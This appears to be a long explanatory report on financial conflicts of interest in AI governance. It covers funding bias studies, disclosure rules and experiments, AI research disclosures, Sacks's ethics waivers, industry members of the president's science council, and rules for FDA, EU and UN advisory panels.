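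The larger limitation of Abdalla and Abdalla's study is that it did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. It had data only on affiliations, whereas Barnes and Bero had data on both affiliations and findings. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that companies intend to influence universities, and that the tobacco industry's intentions are known only because of litigation. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* likewise attributes outsiders' knowledge of how tobacco companies shaped research to millions of pages of internal documents.

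They also point out that Google used the same argument in its own defence when it questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles for instances of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends the rules, or the officials who write them, to its own benefit. The team looked for 27 ways this can happen, from lobbying to playing down risks, and found 249 instances. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The paper's definition of "Big AI" includes Nvidia as well as the labs.

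These counts depend heavily on which articles the team chose and how it labelled them. The team drew 25 articles from a collection that experts had put together on the subject and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article separately, and their initial labels matched completely for only 21 of the 100 articles and didn't overlap at all for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which makes the final labels more considered, but another team might still choose different ones.

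Birhane and colleagues describe their study as descriptive and say it can't show that any of these tactics changed a regulation. The study also can't separate false assurances from true ones, because an executive who minimises a risk fits one of its categories however large the risk is. Foundations that support work on technology and society fund the laboratory that led the study, and readers should take that into account as they would a company's grant.

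A survey that asked researchers inside and outside AI companies for the same risk estimates would address the question more directly, but a difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret. People who think AI is harmless may be more willing to work for a chip company, and people who fear it may join a lab's safety team. Employees also see models that outsiders don't. A better test would be to follow the same people as they changed employers, or to copy Oostrom's method by having a company and an independent team evaluate the same model on the same tasks. If the company's results were consistently more reassuring, its financial interest would be a much more likely explanation.

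## Disclosure of financial ties

Barnes and Bero could connect tobacco money with mistaken reviews of passive smoking only because they could find out which reviewers had taken the money. Disclosure rules exist to spare readers that search. Medicine and finance have had such rules for decades, but research has found that they often don't lead to better decisions, especially when the adviser can't avoid the conflict.

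### Where disclosure is compulsory

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 5,400 medical journals use a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In the version the paper reproduces, authors report any support for the submitted work and financial relationships from the past 36 months that could appear to influence it, such as consulting fees, shares or patents. The form sets no minimum sum. Editors see the answers, and readers see them when the article appears. Hiding a tie breaches academic ethics, and a journal may correct or retract the article, but journals rely mainly on authors to be honest.

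American drug and device makers must report what they give to doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes these reports in a searchable register called Open Payments. In 2026 companies must report any payment or gift worth $13.82 or more, and smaller ones too if a doctor's total for the year exceeds $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* lists 17.07 million records from 1,833 companies, with a total value of $14.67 billion.

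A company that fails to report a payment faces a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000, up to $150,000 for each year's report. If it knowingly left payments out, the penalty is $10,000 to $100,000 per payment, up to $1 million. CMS adjusts these sums for inflation. The law firm AGG describes a settlement of more than $46 million that included the largest penalty so far under this law (*Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Pays Over $46M to Resolve AKS and FCA Allegations*). Given the caps, most of the money was probably for the alleged kickbacks and false claims, not the missing reports.

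The FDA's rule (21 CFR Part 54) covers fewer people and larger sums. Under *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), a company seeking FDA approval for a drug or device must disclose the financial interests of the outside researchers who tested it, and of their spouses and dependent children. It must report any pay that depends on the result and any patent or similar right in the product, whatever the value. It must also report shares in the trial's sponsor worth more than $50,000, or any shares if the sponsor isn't publicly traded, and other payments of more than $25,000, such as consulting retainers. If a researcher has none of these interests, the company certifies that instead. FDA staff expect about 712 certifications and 71 disclosures a year.

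The FDA may refuse to accept an application that lacks this information. If an interest raises serious doubts about a study, the agency can audit the data, ask for another study or refuse to rely on the first one. This is a big advantage over a note at the end of a journal article, because an expert body reads the disclosure and can act on it. The company has to list any researchers it employs but doesn't have to describe their finances, presumably because an employee's interest is obvious.

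Stock analysts must vouch for their own sincerity. In the 1990s, the ratio of their "buy" to "sell" recommendations rose from about 6:1 to 50:1, according to Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended its shares. Many banks were seeking business from the companies their analysts rated.

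Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Analyst Certification has required analysts to certify in each research report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and to disclose whether any part of their pay depends on the recommendation. Each quarter, they must also give their firm a certification covering interviews and other public appearances. If an analyst fails to do so, the firm must notify its regulator and disclose the failure in that analyst's reports for the next 120 days. An analyst who recommends Nvidia's shares on television must therefore certify the remark afterwards, but Nvidia's chief executive doesn't have to certify anything when he says on television that AI is safe.

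### Experiments on whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a financial interest protects listeners only if they discount the advice by about as much as the interest has distorted it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 experiment, which Cain also describes in his dissertation. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and made their own guess.

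Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note in large, bold type explaining how the adviser earned money, and others saw no note. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
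| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher. Estimators' guesses moved further from the advice, but by only about $2.50, and that change could have been due to chance. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

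The students tended to undervalue the jars, which makes the result harder to interpret. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and so less accurate. The fall in estimators' earnings also fell just short of statistical significance. The team therefore ran a similar experiment with 261 people using Pittsburgh house prices, which participants could judge better. This time estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, but they still earned less when the conflict was disclosed (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

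Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public to choose between two rolls of a die, each with its own list of prizes. In a trial run, 98% of people preferred roll A. Some advisers would get a prize only if the person they advised chose roll B, and most of them recommended it. Without disclosure, 53% of the people who received this recommendation followed it. When advisers had to disclose their interest, 81% of recipients followed it, although they trusted the advice less.

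Sah and colleagues think people felt pressure to help the adviser once both sides knew what the adviser wanted. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose in private. Someone watching Huang on television is unlikely to feel that pressure, but an official who meets him in person might.

### Conflicts that advisers can avoid

Disclosure has much better results when advisers can decline the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only nine of the dots. Advisers who could not avoid the conflict again gave worse advice when they disclosed it, overstating the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 without disclosure.

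In the next experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person guessed correctly and $10 if the other person guessed at least 100 dots too many. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 arrangement. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% chose it. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. The share who accepted the conflict of interest fell from 39% without disclosure to 16% when disclosure was compulsory. It fell to 23% when disclosure was voluntary, because the person being advised would learn if an adviser had kept quiet. Grossman and Milgrom described this effect as unravelling, in which people treat silence as bad news.

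A professor can turn down a consulting contract, and an organisation that rates AI labs can refuse a donation, but Huang can't avoid an interest in Nvidia's success while he runs the company. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers believe they should put clients first, and increase it when they believe self-interest comes first. Doctors are expected to put patients first, but a chief executive has a duty to shareholders, so disclosure seems less likely to reduce a chief executive's bias.

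### Evidence from journals and doctors

Peer reviewers don't seem to make much use of disclosures either. John and colleagues ran a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, in which only some reviewers received the authors' disclosures. The average quality score was 2.74 out of 5 with the disclosures and 2.70 without them. Even when authors had declared a conflict, scores were no lower with disclosure. Reviewers said they could correct for conflicts, but when asked what score they would have given with or without the disclosures, they hardly changed it.

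The trial covered only one journal, and reviewers may be right not to mark down a study if they find no flaw in it. But reviewers who know that sponsors can choose favourable comparisons should look harder for flaws, and there is no sign in the scores that they did.

Laws requiring disclosure of payments to doctors have had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research showing that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins after the state passed a disclosure law. Prescriptions for cheap generic drugs also fell, so the law may have done more than remove a bias towards expensive brands. The federal law behind Open Payments had little effect on the average payment, and companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

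Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works well, particularly when people get feedback or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain's reputation is tied to scepticism about disclosure, but the objection is a good one for AI, where a biased forecast may look like an honest one.

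### Disclosure in AI research

No general disclosure rule covers people who write about AI safety, so practice varies widely. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks.

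In October 2024, the authors added a note to the article saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were expressing only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate because the note doesn't name the companies. Anyone could have looked up the ties, since founders publicise their companies, but a legislator reading the article would have had to check 17 people. The omission doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong, and 12 authors without such ties agreed with it. Casper and colleagues also had a reason to draw attention to the omission, because they want governments to act sooner.

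FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch added a disclosure of the funding to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

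Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part knowing who had funded the work, but it couldn't have shown whether OpenAI kept its word. Epoch's plan to keep some problems hidden from OpenAI was a better way to check this, because a model that had merely memorised answers would do worse on the hidden problems.

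*AI Security Priorities*, published by the American research organisation RAND in July 2026, has a much fuller statement. It names the authors who work for the testing company Irregular and says that two of them co-founded and partly own the company. It also says that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the recommendations. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from the chapter on agents.

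RAND gave this statement to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the affected organisations, and asked them whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' companies. RAND cites research showing that reviewers scrutinise work more closely when they know about conflicts of interest. John and colleagues found no such effect on reviewers' scores, but asking reviewers specific questions, as RAND did, may work better than sending them a disclosure form. Other authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and for the organisations Prometheus and Redwood Research. The title page lists these employers, but the statement doesn't cover what they might gain.

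### The philosophers' letter

In July 2026, two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. About 170 people had signed it by the time they explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They said that technology companies now pay for a lot of research on the ethics of AI, and that an industry can skew a field simply by supporting the questions it likes. An editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the letter.

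*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, gives a good reason why it matters who paid for a philosopher's argument. Readers can inspect the argument for themselves, but they can't see which questions the author ignored or which strong objections the author passed over quickly. The essay supports disclosure but objects to parts of the letter, including its call for authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees and to add disclosures to work they have already published.

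The essay's main objection is that the letter concentrates on industry. Philosophers find it easier to publish criticism of AI than praise, and chatbots have made their teaching harder, so they have reasons to dislike it. Large foundations also influence which research gets done. These are real secondary interests, though a journal could not reasonably ask every author to declare a wish for promotion. It could require authors to name every outside funder, as the letter recommends. The essay does so, acknowledging a grant from the John Templeton Foundation.

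Some philosophers who commented on the letter worried about where it would lead. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked whether journals would go on to reject work with industry ties. Callender replied that the letter was a call for transparency only. Patrick Lin signed the letter but asked whether authors would have to report travel expenses for a conference. O'Connor said that professors in California already had to report them, but Lin, a professor there, disagreed. A rule without clear limits would produce many such disputes. One advantage of the exact dollar thresholds that the FDA and CMS use is that they help avoid this.

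### Who pays the groups that rate labs

Organisations that evaluate AI labs may have financial ties to them, though people who distrust the labs often turn to these evaluators. The online article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first. The article reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings. It also reports that SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy.

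These ties don't show that the ranking is wrong. Anthropic might come first because its practices are better than its rivals', and SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score more than once, from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7. SaferAI also publishes its method, so a sceptic could rescore the companies to check whether Anthropic still came first. Even so, a reader who sees only the ranking would want to know that an Anthropic investor helped pay for it.

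The article also criticises Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it says supplies 30% to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's co-founders, now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that these ties had affected any grant. It gives $336 million both as the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011, so its figures need checking.

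METR, which tests models before release, has sought donors outside this network, but it still depends on the labs for access. A list of donors would not reveal this dependence.

### What a chief executive could tell a legislature

Suppose that, before testifying on AI safety, Huang had to describe his interests in as much detail as the FDA and RAND ask for. The table compares what he might write with what the US House of Representatives requires from witnesses outside government.

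| Interest | What Huang could disclose | Does the House rule require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | He runs a company that sells AI chips | Yes |
| Shares | He owns at least 3% of Nvidia, worth about $150 billion at the price it paid for its own shares in the July quarter | No |
| Dependence on deployment | Data centres bring in about 93% of revenue, and a 10% fall in those sales would cost about $6.7 billion of profit a quarter | No |
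| Stakes in labs | Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among equity investments of $99 billion | No |
| Guarantees | Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus OpenAI will use | No |
| Safety products | Nvidia sells products for confining and monitoring AI agents | No |
| Research funding | Nvidia is giving British safety researchers $250 million of computing time | No |
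| Government money | Federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing | Yes, for the past 36 months |
| Personal ties | Any close relationship with someone at a customer the hearing may discuss | No |

The House asks whether a witness is a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject, but not how much money is involved. The Senate, where Huang testified in December, has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

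Most of what Huang would disclose is already public, and senators already know that he sells chips. In the earlier example, an assurance from a seller who would call 90% of unsafe products safe raised a listener's confidence only from 70% to 72%. A disclosure would not change the 72% figure, because the listener had already allowed for the seller's interest.

Disclosure would make more difference if the speaker were a professor whom the listener believed to be scrupulous. The professor's assurance would raise the listener's confidence to 96%. If the listener then learned that the professor had co-founded an AI company, and assumed that such a person would call half of all unsafe products safe, confidence would fall to 82%. Huang's financial interest is much larger than the professor's, but disclosing it would change the listener's confidence less.

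The less familiar items in the table could still help. A senator who knew about the guarantee would understand that a rule against OpenAI might cost Nvidia more than lost chip sales. Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive also mattered to senators, who could not have found it in Nvidia's accounts.

A committee might learn more by having an independent expert testify beside him. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who heard only a conflicted adviser took the advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they knew which adviser was which, heard both at the same time and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A committee can arrange the first two conditions, but it can't make bias obvious in a forecast about human extinction.

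## Officials and advisers with a stake in AI

A senator who listens to Huang can allow for his interest in Nvidia before she decides. If an official with the same interest makes the decision, nobody can allow for that interest beforehand. American law therefore requires more than disclosure from people who work in the executive branch, and makes it a crime for them to act on some of their conflicts of interest.

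### The criminal rule on officials' finances

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids executive-branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. Giving advice or recommendations counts as taking part. The rule also covers special government employees, who are temporary staff and often come from industry.

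Suppose an official at the Commerce Department owns $100,000 of Nvidia shares, and her manager asks her to review Nvidia's application to export chips. She can't work on it under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), because the application is a particular matter (it concerns a specific company) and approving it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on her finances. The same would apply if her husband, minor child or business partner owned the shares, or if she were negotiating for a job at Nvidia. Her adult children's shares would not count.

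A rule aimed at an identifiable group of companies, such as chip designers, is also a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects a large and varied part of the population is not. The official in the example couldn't help rewrite the export rules for AI chips, but she could probably help decide whether schools should teach programming.

An official can comply with section 208 by recusing herself. In a letter released by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), the nominee for US chief technology officer promised not to take part in matters that section 208 covers. Recusal works less well for someone whose whole job is AI policy, because it would leave them little to do.

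She could also sell the shares. Most federal employees can postpone the capital gains tax on a sale that the ethics rules require, but special government employees can't. Selling doesn't always end an official's ties to a company. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, filed paperwork saying that he had divested from his private equity firm. Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026) reported in *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties* that his ethics records still allowed him to use the firm for accounting and health cover, possibly indefinitely.

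Her last option is a waiver, though very small holdings don't need one. After she fully discloses her interest, the official who appointed her can find in writing beforehand that it is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect her service. For a member of an advisory committee, the appointing official can instead certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. This test is much looser because a strong enough need can excuse an interest of any size. Members of the public can request a copy of either kind of waiver.

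Breaking the rule can lead to a year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful. A neighbouring section of the code excludes the president, the vice-president, members of Congress and federal judges. The usual justification for excluding the president is that nobody else can exercise his constitutional powers if he stands aside. The rule also doesn't cover private citizens who advise a president informally, since they hold no office.

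### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. In March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave him a waiver for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let him work on rules for the whole industry while keeping some interests in it. The Lever reported that Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

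Sacks kept interests in private digital-asset companies worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. The small percentage makes the "not so substantial" finding easier to defend, but 3.8% of a $1 billion portfolio would still be $38 million, enough to matter to most people.

The argument over David Sacks's AI holdings was bigger. Axios (2025) reported that a June 2025 White House memo described him as selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The campaign group Public Citizen called for his resignation in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, which cites a New York Times count of at least 449 such investments.

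These counts are hard to interpret. Most software companies now use AI, so many of the 400 might gain little from any particular White House decision. But a venture capital firm usually makes most of its money from a few big successes, and one such success could be worth more than everything Sacks sold.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Fortune (2025) reports that he also denied the Times's conclusion that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit".

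Sacks could be right about what he gave up and still have kept too much, as Clark says, because the money he lost by selling xAI doesn't reduce what he could gain from his remaining investments. The ethics office's approval is less reassuring than it would normally be, because the president has just dismissed its director and the president's own lawyer signs the waivers. NOTUS's *The White House Has Given Howard Lutnick a ‘Limited’ Waiver* reports that Warrington also found Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's large holdings in finance and property "not so substantial" and let him keep them temporarily.

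Nobody has shown that money changed Sacks's advice. He pushed for an executive order against state AI laws and, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), negotiated a deal for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips. The project campaigns against corporate influence in government. Someone with no financial stake in AI who sincerely believed in fast growth and light regulation would have done both. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, said he objected more to Sacks's judgment than to his conflicts of interest.

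Special government employees have looser ethics rules because the law expects them to work no more than 130 days a year, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) explained in a letter to Sacks. Warren and other Democrats asked whether he had exceeded that limit. He left the post in March 2026.

### Chip executives on the president's science council

The same month, Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the 13 people Trump appointed to it, including the heads of four suppliers: Jensen Huang, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Dell of the server maker Dell and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents out cloud capacity. The council also included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies run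 AI labs.

Scientific American reported that only one of the first 13 members Trump named to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was a university researcher, and that at least nine were billionaires. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, described this as a departure from earlier councils. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s first science advisors have a financial stake in AI*, found that all 13, including the university researcher, had a financial interest in AI. The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump had room to add people without such an interest.

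The council's membership matters more now that Trump has asked it for a report on the risks of AI. Members from outside government normally serve as special government employees, so section 208 applies to their work for the council. But the section covers only particular matters, and a general report on AI's risks might be too broad to count as one. Huang might have to stand aside from a recommendation on chip exports, unless he had a waiver, but still be free to help write a chapter on whether AI could cause human extinction, where his conflict could do the most damage.

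A separate law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented. A committee of suppliers and labs might pass that test because its members disagree about how dangerous AI is, even though they share an interest in its spread.

### Calls to and from the president

Huang doesn't need a council seat to advise Trump. He told Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, that the president "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about subjects such as jobs and national security. Their friendship began with a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, and Air Force One later collected Huang in Alaska on the way to a state visit to China. Senator Warren complained that he had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at the club but not to testify before a Senate committee. (He did testify in December.)

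Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit and told him that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) describes Trump as increasingly echoing Huang. It is hard to tell which of them influenced the other. A president who dislikes regulation may prefer to call an executive who agrees with him, much as tobacco companies sought out sympathetic scientists.

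Huang also owes Trump a favour. He resigned from Nvidia in November over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Trump personally intervened to get him reinstated. Huang's gratitude is a secondary interest that gives him another reason not to tell the president anything unwelcome.

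Other companies seek influence too. OpenAI and Google spent months lobbying for the order against state AI laws. Private conversations with a president don't have to be publicly recorded, so outsiders can't compare what each company asked for.

### The Trump family's investments

Trump has his own financial interests in AI. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post finding that his family's businesses had become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow it down. Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has not put his assets in a blind trust, where an independent trustee would invest them without telling him what the investments are. He has continued to buy and sell shares while in office.

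Asked about the family's businesses in general, the White House has said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. The children's role may keep him out of daily decisions, but he can still know what he owns and which policies would make it more valuable. Under the medical definition, that is a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it.

The Revolving Door Project also says that weeks before the chip deal with the Emirates in May 2025, the man who controls the country's sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing doesn't show that the deposit bought the deal, and the deal also served the administration's stated aim of selling American technology abroad. If an ordinary official had owned the company, though, section 208 would probably have kept that official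 out of the negotiations.

### How drug panels screen their members

The FDA has had to deal with conflicts of interest among its advisers for decades. It asks panels of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve, and many of the best-qualified experts have worked for drug companies. Before each meeting, panel members report any interests in companies that the meeting could affect. The FDA then excludes those with a disqualifying interest or grants them a waiver. It has to publish each waiver before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it.

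In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied how company ties affected 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to a drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug. Those who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

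In Pham-Kanter's study, advisers with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors voted much like advisers without ties. Their interests may have cancelled out, or companies may all want to hire the most respected experts, who may be the hardest to sway. The study can't rule out that companies recruit advisers who already like their drugs.

The result for members with several ties is less reassuring about AI than about drugs. A vote on one company's drug can help that company and hurt its rivals, so an expert paid by all of them has no obvious favourite. But a decision on whether to restrict AI would help or hurt Nvidia and most of its customers together, so someone with shares in five AI companies has a larger interest in that decision than someone with shares in one.

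Advisers' ties to companies can decide a vote. In February 2005, a panel considered whether to allow the painkiller Vioxx back on the market after Merck had withdrawn it because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The panel voted 17 to 15 in favour. The New York Times found that ten members had ties to makers of this type of drug and had voted nine to one for Vioxx. Without them, the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against. Vioxx never returned to the market, partly because a panel's vote is only advice. A study of 221 drug meetings found that removing conflicted members would not have reversed any majority, so cases like Vioxx seem to be rare.

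### The European and UN panels

Two newer bodies give scientific advice on AI itself. The European Union's AI Act created a panel of independent experts who can alert regulators to a dangerous model. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses research and has no regulatory power.

| Body | Who can't be a member or vote | What outsiders can see | Who enforces the rules |
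| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US president's science council | No ban on company heads, but section 208 applies to particular matters | Waivers, on request | White House counsel grants waivers, and the Justice Department can prosecute |
| FDA drug panels | Members with a disqualifying interest, unless they have a waiver | Waivers and reasons, before the meeting | The FDA, and the Justice Department under section 208 |
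| EU AI Act scientific panel | Anyone who isn't independent of providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Each expert's declaration of interests | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN employees, and more than two people from one country or organisation | Members must disclose conflicts, but the resolution sets no detailed form | No separate enforcement body |

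The European rule is the strictest about AI companies, but its wording covers AI providers, not hardware suppliers. Nvidia would be covered because it releases its own models. An expert with shares in a company that only builds data centres might meet the independence requirement, and the AI Office would have to notice the conflict in the expert's declaration of interests.

The UN panel doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies. Its limit of two members per organisation prevents one company from dominating it, but several companies with a common interest could each have someone on it. The UN can't prosecute a member who leaves something out of a declaration, so it relies mostly on members to be honest and on journalists to find omissions.

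### What strict rules would cost

The best objection to strict exclusion is that it removes the people who know most. A ban on anyone with a past tie to the industry would exclude many academics as well as company employees, because many of the AI professors in Abdalla and Abdalla's study had taken money from technology companies. Congress removed a cap on conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA panels in 2012, after the agency had trouble filling seats.

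But panels can use people's knowledge without giving them a vote. At an FDA meeting, the drug company presents its data and answers questions, and an industry representative may join the discussion but not vote. Huang could also explain to the science council how chips can limit what an AI agent does, then leave before its members decide what to advise.

This works best when the question is clear in advance. A drug panel knows which drug it is judging and has the trial results. A council on the risks of AI first has to decide which risks to study, and an executive could influence that choice by talking, even without a vote. An expert without a stake might also miss a danger that an insider would think of. The sensible compromise is probably to let insiders suggest questions and supply evidence, and to have people with no stake write the conclusions.

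### The government's own stakes

A government can profit from AI even if none of its officials own shares in AI companies. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, up from the 15% that officials had expected on an earlier chip. Senators from both parties had warned that such sales could erode America's lead in AI. China's regulators later blocked most of the H200 sales.

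If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the US government would receive a fee of $2.5 billion. That is well under a thousandth of federal spending, so it seems unlikely that a careful official would let it outweigh a serious security risk. But a president could present the fee as a victory, and he couldn't do that if he refused the licence.

The government also owns part of Intel, a chip designer and manufacturer. Under terms announced in August 2025, it took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants Intel was already due to receive. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These terms limit its power over Intel, but it still gains when Intel's shares rise. Nvidia, the largest supplier, is also a part-owner of Intel, having invested $5 billion.

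Trump has also suggested that the government could own shares in AI companies, so that the public would benefit from their success. Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have proposed versions of this idea. Government ownership would make safety decisions more expensive. In June 2026, the government put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company shut off public access to them. If the government had owned 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion and a similar order had cut the lab's value by a tenth, taxpayers would have lost $5 billion.

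Huang was sceptical of the proposal, partly because Americans already benefit from the taxes that AI companies pay. He is right about the taxes, but they have also always given the government a financial interest in AI companies. Shares and export fees increase that interest and tie it to particular companies, so an official can more easily see what a decision against one of them would cost the government.

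### A testing centre close to the White House

The federal body that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

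An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports this. It relays a report by The Information and describes a plan for three senior officials from the centre to work under Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios also co-chairs the science council, the government's main group of industry advisers, which is writing the risk report. If the plan went ahead, he would supervise some of the government's testers as well.

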